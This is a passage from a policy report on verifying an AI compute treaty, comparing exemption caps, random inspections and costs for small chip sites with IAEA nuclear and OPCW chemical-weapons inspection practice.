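| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training ban in the draft treaty | 8 | 27 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Training ban in the draft treaty | 80 | 270 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 800 | 2,700 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 8,000 | 27,000 |

To prevent a violation within a year, the cap has to be below these numbers, and the lower ones are safer limits. The 30 percent figure is an assumption, and a small network may do much better. By Epoch AI's rough formula, 17 sites with 16 H100s each would lose only about 40 percent of their efficiency, so their 272 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The training methods are also still improving.

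A cap based on the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would exempt almost nothing. The invented country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents has 5,000 sites with four each. A cap of 80 H100-equivalents would cover 20 of these sites and save 80 of the 31,200 inspector-days needed to visit all sites. With a cap of 270, the country could exempt 67 sites and would have to refuse the other 4,933. The post-training limit would exempt only one eight-chip server in the whole country. Handling applications for so few exemptions would probably take the authorities more work than the exemptions saved.

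A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow much larger exemptions. A cap of 8,000 H100-equivalents would exempt 2,000 of the 5,000 smallest sites and save 8,000 inspector-days a year. A cap of 27,000 would exempt all 5,000, plus 233 of the sites with 30 chips, and save about 21,000 inspector-days a year. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin of one half, which would reduce the cap of 8,000 to 4,000.

The cap also limits the exempt total if an inspectorate misjudges how many small sites there are. With only a threshold of 16 per site, the invented country exempts 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months if spreading the work across sites loses no efficiency. In the version with many small sites, the same threshold exempts 100,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A cap would keep the total to 8,000 in both cases, though the state would have to turn down more owners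 in the second.

The national authority could run such a cap much as states handle nuclear exemptions. Each owner would declare its chips and apply for an exemption from routine visits. The authority would grant exemptions until the total reached the cap, and a place would open when an exempt owner closed its site or grew too large. The inspectorate would keep the list and could still visit a site if something looked wrong. This works only if small sites declare their chips.

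The cap could exempt every chip owner in some countries. A country whose only AI chips were 2,000 H100-equivalents at universities and hospitals would be far below a cap of 8,000. It could get a chip version of the small quantities protocol, with one report a year and no routine visits. Under a cap of 80, hardly any country with a serious university would qualify. The 2005 revision of the protocol restored the initial report and the right to inspect, which suggests that a chip version should keep both.

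States could also combine their exemptions. To have enough plutonium for a bomb, eight states would each have to contribute a kilogram and move it across borders to one place. But two states with 8,000 exempt H100s each could share a training run over the internet without moving any chips, and they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six months if they lost no efficiency. The cap would have to be lower for states that might cooperate this way.

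### Time, aging and the missing eight kilograms

A small number of chips can do more computing the longer they run, whereas a kilogram of plutonium remains an eighth of the IAEA's amount for a bomb however long a state waits. The 10²⁴ FLOP that 80 H100s perform in one year would take 40 H100s two years and 16 H100s five. Every cap therefore depends on how long a violator would be willing to keep a run going. If Rahman is right that runs of about two years would be worthwhile under the draft treaty, the caps of 80 and 8,000 have to fall to about 40 and 4,000.

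The IAEA also considers time, but uses it to decide how often and how intensively to inspect. Its analysts estimate how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each route, and shorter routes get more frequent and intensive checks. The agency classes routes of two years or less as near term, those of two to five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. If these categories were applied to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a single site, the two-year line would fall at 40 H100s and the five-year line at 16, which is the draft treaty's threshold. But a state with thousands of exempt sites could be in the near-term category even if each site were in the long-term one, so an inspectorate would have to apply the method to the state's total.

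Hidden chips are a shorter-lived problem than hidden plutonium, which remains usable for thousands of years. AI servers stay in use for about five years, and a violator needs replacements and spare parts. If an inspectorate missed some chips in the first year but controlled new sales well, the hidden stock would shrink. However, aging gives less protection than it may seem, because an old H100 performs as many operations as when it was new until it breaks. It is worth less only because newer chips are faster, and a limit in FLOP does not depend on what newer chips can do.

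Owners of lawful sites would use up the cap by replacing old servers, since a new server can have more than twice the computing power of the old one. The authority would then have to withdraw exemptions from owners who had done nothing unusual.

The hardest difference to overcome is the lack of agreement on how much training is dangerous. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is also a convention, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about six, but that difference hardly affects an exemption limit of one kilogram. The training limits in the table range from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the caps that follow from them differ by a factor of a thousand. States that could not agree on the training limit would not agree on the cap either.

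The dangerous amount may also fall. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, after four years a violator could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run of today with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 100 H100s could do that in a year, so a cap of 8,000 would be 80 times too high. The cap would stay safe only if restrictions on AI research prevented these gains or if the inspectorate kept lowering it. INFCIRC/153 offers no model for lowering a cap, because it only lets the Board of Governors raise the exemption limits for all states.

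## Chemical weapons inspections: one threshold for declaring, another for visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 bans chemical weapons but lets industry keep using many of the chemicals that could go into them. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), therefore has much the same problem as a chip inspectorate would. Its small staff has to watch thousands of lawful plants, any of which might be misused. To manage this, the Convention sets one threshold for declaring a plant and, in most cases, a higher one for visiting it.

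### Limits from grams to hundreds of tonnes

The Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A fourth group covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The limits are in Parts VI to IX of the Convention's Verification Annex.

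| Chemicals | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with a star | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
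| Unlisted, others | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Like the nuclear exemption, Schedule 1 has an aggregate cap. A state may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything. This exemption is small compared with the cap, since it would take 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne in a year. Sixteen H100s, by contrast, are a fifth of the 80 that could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

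Most Schedule 2 chemicals are in part B, for which a site must declare amounts above one tonne and can expect inspections above ten tonnes. For every Schedule 2 chemical, the declaration limit is a tenth of the inspection limit, according to UK government guidance for companies (2025). A site must also declare if it exceeded the limit in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*. Under a similar rule for chips, a laboratory that cut its cluster from 30 H100s to 15 would have to keep declaring it for three more years.

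For Schedule 3, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* sets the threshold for declaring a site at 30 tonnes and the threshold for opening it to inspection at 200 tonnes. Inspectors visit every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold for that schedule at least once and then return according to risk, but they choose Schedule 3 sites at random.

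### Thousands of ordinary chemical plants

The fourth group, "other chemical production facilities", is by far the largest. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires a declaration from any site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, unless it makes only explosives or hydrocarbons. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for a plant that makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Although none of these plants makes a listed chemical, the OPCW inspects them because someone could convert their complex equipment to make chemical weapons.

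In a short declaration, the state gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the number of plants, and the amount produced as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A chip declaration could also use ranges for small owners, which would reveal less to competitors. But if the lowest range ran from 1 to 100 chips, inspectors could not tell whether a site had lost half its chips.

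The OPCW (2025) gives the following numbers for 2024. The last column divides the inspector-days for each group by the number of visits.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
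| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

The higher threshold for visits exempts half of the declared Schedule 2 sites from inspection. In the largest group, it exempts only 176 of 4,617 sites, because most of them have a single limit of 200 tonnes for both declarations and visits. The workload for that group stays down because inspectors visit so few of the sites. At the 2024 pace, they would need 32 years to visit each site once.

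Even these short visits took about 8.3 inspector-days each, twice the figure assumed for a small chip site in the invented country. Counting 30 chips should take less time than touring a chemical plant, but the travel is the same. The OPCW reduces travel by inspecting several sites on one trip, which it did 54 times in 2024.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

The Convention requires the OPCW to choose sites for inspection at random, taking into account a fair geographical spread, what it knows about each site, and proposals from states. States never agreed on how to use their proposals, so the OPCW uses a method that leaves them out. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) calls this method an interim measure, and the OPCW was still using it in 2023.

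The method multiplies several factors to give each site a relevance score. A site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemical gets a factor of 7, and any other site gets 1. The factor for product type is 1, 3 or 7, based on what inspectors learned from earlier visits. The factor for size is 1 for sites that make 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 3 for those that make 1,000 to 10,000, and 1 for anything larger. The score also rises with the number of plants and falls after a visit.

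The OPCW then divides each state's uninspected sites into three equal pools by score. It reserves some visits for sites it has already inspected and assigns 85 percent of the rest to the top pool, 10 percent to the middle and 5 percent to the bottom. A site in the top pool is about 17 times as likely to be visited as one in the bottom pool, but any site can be selected. The OPCW later reserved 20 percent of all visits for repeat visits, so the top pool gets about 68 percent of the total.

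A site's score affects its chance of a visit mainly by determining which pool it falls in. In 2021 the median score was 47 in the top pool, 9 in the middle and 1 at the bottom, according to the OPCW (2022). Within a pool, the OPCW (2023) found that the score made no significant difference to which sites inspectors visited. One reason may be that half of a site's chance of selection within its state doesn't depend on the score.

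The choice of sites also depends on geography. For this part of the calculation, a state gets one point plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool. A state with 4 sites gets 2 points and a state with 400 gets 11, so each site in the first state counts about 18 times as much. This spreads the burden among governments. Even so, the OPCW (2020) reported that in 2019 it chose 169 of these plants, in 37 countries, and missed its preferred target of reaching 60 percent of the states with sites to inspect.

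The Convention also caps the number of visits a state has to accept each year. For Schedule 3 sites and the largest group together, the cap is three visits plus 5 percent of the state's declared sites, or 20 visits if that is lower. A state with 100 sites can receive at most 8 visits a year, and a state with 340 or more can receive at most 20. Some states have reached their cap, and the OPCW had to move visits to other countries (OPCW 2017).

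### Small plants that can switch products

A threshold in tonnes can miss the plants that would be most useful to a weapons program. A large plant that makes one product all year may be hard to convert, while a small one that changes products every few weeks already has adaptable equipment and staff who know how to use it. According to UK government guidance (2016), unlisted-chemical plants are relevant to the Convention because of their "versatile production capabilities".

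The scoring method partly addresses this criticism. A site with one plant making 500 tonnes a year of a fluorine compound in the highest product category scores 49. A site with one plant making 50,000 tonnes a year of a product in the lowest category, with none of the three elements, scores 1. So the smaller plant is far more likely to be in the top pool.

But the score can only rank plants that are on the list. A flexible plant that makes 150 tonnes a year of mixed products without the three elements is below the limit, and so is one that makes 25 tonnes a year of a phosphorus compound. Converting the second plant to make a nerve agent would take time and special equipment, but if it could then produce the agent at the same rate, it would make a tonne in about 15 days, which is the most the Convention lets a state hold. The practical argument for leaving such plants out is that the OPCW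 already visits only 3 percent of listed plants a year, and a lower limit would add many small firms, most of them harmless.

That argument is weaker for chips, which are easy to report and need no conversion. A small chip site's relevance depends more on its internet connection, its memory, and whether its owner controls other sites. An inspectorate could score small sites on these points, but only if their owners had declared them.

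### Are there too few visits?

States have argued for years about how many industry inspections the OPCW should carry out, and where. A 2008 review conference favored directing visits toward more relevant plants, which led to the 2011 scoring method. The 2011 budget paid for 127 visits to the largest group. From 2015 to 2019, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections of all types each year. The number fell to 82 in 2020, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024.

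The current dispute is over whether to return to 241 inspections a year. According to India (2025), the OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and budgeted for 241 in 2027. India urged it to carry out all 241, calling this a restoration rather than an increase. India had also argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections in 2026 without a larger nominal budget. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports 241.

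If all 41 additional visits had gone to the largest group, inspectors would have seen 178 of its 4,441 sites in 2024, or 4 percent instead of 3. That increase would make little difference to a violator that needs only one plant. Additional visits matter more against a violation that involves many sites. Training an AI model across small sites could be such a violation.

### What inspectors find

The OPCW's industry inspections mainly improve the quality of declarations. The 200 inspections in 2024 produced no formal "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that remain after a visit. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three teams arrived at sites that did not qualify for inspection because the declarations were wrong.

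It is hard to tell whether the clean record means the plants are clean. Inspectors have 24 hours at a site in the largest group and must announce the visit at least 120 hours in advance. Sampling is the most direct way to find a chemical that should not be there, but only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 included it, and none did in 2021 or 2022. Five days' notice would be far too long for a chip site, since a violator could erase its records or drive the servers away in an afternoon.

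Trade records also often fail to match. For 2023, states reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the declaration limit between members of the Convention, and 567 of them showed discrepancies, 26 years after the Convention took effect. A chip inspectorate that compared sellers' reports with buyers' declarations should expect many mismatches with innocent causes.

The routine for updating declarations works better. In 2024, states updated the entries for 99.5 percent of the plants in the largest group, although only three-quarters of the states that filed annual declarations did so on time. This is encouraging after the poor first round of the EU's data-center reports. The high update rate shows that known plants stay on the list, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete.

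Governments can leave things out of their declarations, as Syria did. By the end of 2024 it had amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a chemical weapons production facility, four research and development sites and six chemical warfare agents. It made these additions because a special team questioned gaps and contradictions in the declaration. Any state can also request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but no state did so in 2024.

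### Random visits to small chip sites

Chip inspections could use two thresholds, as the chemical system does. Every owner would declare its chips, from a single server upward, but only sites above a higher threshold, such as 100 H100-equivalents, would get yearly visits. The Convention exempts sites between its two limits from routine visits. With the same exemption for chips, a violator could avoid routine visits by spreading its work across sites it knew were exempt. It would be better to treat small chip sites as the OPCW treats its largest group of sites, by visiting a few at random.

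The invented country has 7,000 sites below 100 H100-equivalents, averaging about 11 each. Suppose 600 of them secretly take part in a violation. Together they would have about 6,900 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months if spreading the work lost no efficiency. Inspectors visit 30 different sites a year, picked at random.

Each visit has a chance of 6,400 in 7,000, or about 91.4 percent, of going to an innocent site. The chance that all 30 do so is about 0.914³⁰, or 7 percent. The inspectors therefore have a 93 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 600. (The exact chance is very slightly higher, because they never visit the same site twice.)

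If only 35 of the 7,000 sites take part, each visit has a 99.5 percent chance of going to an innocent site. Thirty visits then have about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.995³⁰) of reaching at least one participating site. To raise this to 90 percent, the inspectorate would need about 450 visits. Each participating site would then have a 93.6 percent chance (1 − 450/7,000) of going unvisited, and the chance that all 35 go unvisited would be about 10 percent (0.936³⁵).

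Random visits work best against large violations. Thirty-five average sites together have about 400 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks. If the ban starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator needs hundreds of small sites, so a few dozen visits a year may deter it. If the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty, the same number of visits will probably miss the violation.

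Short runs are even harder to catch. If inspectors spread 450 visits evenly over the year, only about 87 fall within any ten-week period, and the chance of visiting one of the 35 sites during training drops to 35 percent. A later visit would help only if the site still had some trace of the work.

Inspectors may also visit a site and miss a violation there, since the chip count may match the declaration exactly. Suppose they recognize the violation at one in five of the participating sites they visit. The 93 percent chance with 600 participants then falls to 40 percent, and the 90 percent chance with 35 participants falls to 36 percent. Restoring a 90 percent chance would take about 134 visits in the first case and 2,230 in the second.

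Scoring the sites could make visits more productive, but a violator that knows the formula could use it to avoid them. Suppose the inspectorate copied the OPCW's three pools, and a government placed all 35 of its sites in the bottom one. That pool would have 2,333 sites but get only 22 or 23 of the 450 visits, so the chance of visiting at least one of the government's sites would fall from 90 to 29 percent. The OPCW publishes its formula, but a chip inspectorate could keep part of its own secret, or choose half of its visits without scoring.

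A cap like the Convention's would weaken inspections more. With 7,000 small sites, the invented country would have to accept only 20 visits a year. Those visits would have about an 83 percent chance of reaching at least one participating site if there were 600, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 35. The cap would weaken inspections most in states with many sites, which are also the states that will want it.

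These probabilities apply only to declared sites, because the random draw does not include undeclared ones. A violator that expects visits at declared sites may therefore prefer to hide its chips at undeclared ones.

### The cost compared with a full exemption

The next table compares four ways to treat the 7,000 small sites. It includes 3,200 inspector-days for the country's 220 larger sites, four inspector-days for each visit to a small site, and an hour to check each small site's form. The figures for exempt compute are based on the assumption that every owner obeys the rule.

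| Treatment of small sites | Working days a year | Exempt compute (H100-equivalents) | Chance of reaching one of 600 | Chance of reaching one of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declaration, no visits | 3,200 | 80,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Declaration, 30 random visits | 4,200 | 0 | 93% | 14% |
| Declaration, 450 random visits | 5,900 | 0 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Declaration, visits to all | 32,100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

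Declarations and 30 visits add about 1,000 days to the option that takes the fewest days, and nearly all of that time goes to checking forms. In return, the inspectorate learns where 80,000 H100-equivalents are. If visits took as long as the OPCW's, 450 of them would take about 3,700 days instead of 1,800, still far less than visiting every site. The first year would require more work in any case, because the inspectorate would have to follow up on missing forms.

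Twenty such countries would have 140,000 small sites, about 30 times as many as the OPCW has in its largest group. Thirty visits a year in each country would total 600, three times the number of industry inspections the OPCW made in 2024. Making 450 in each would total 9,000, and no existing inspectorate works on that scale. The inspectorate could instead make about 30 random visits a year in most countries and reserve 450 for a country whose declarations don't match its chip purchases.
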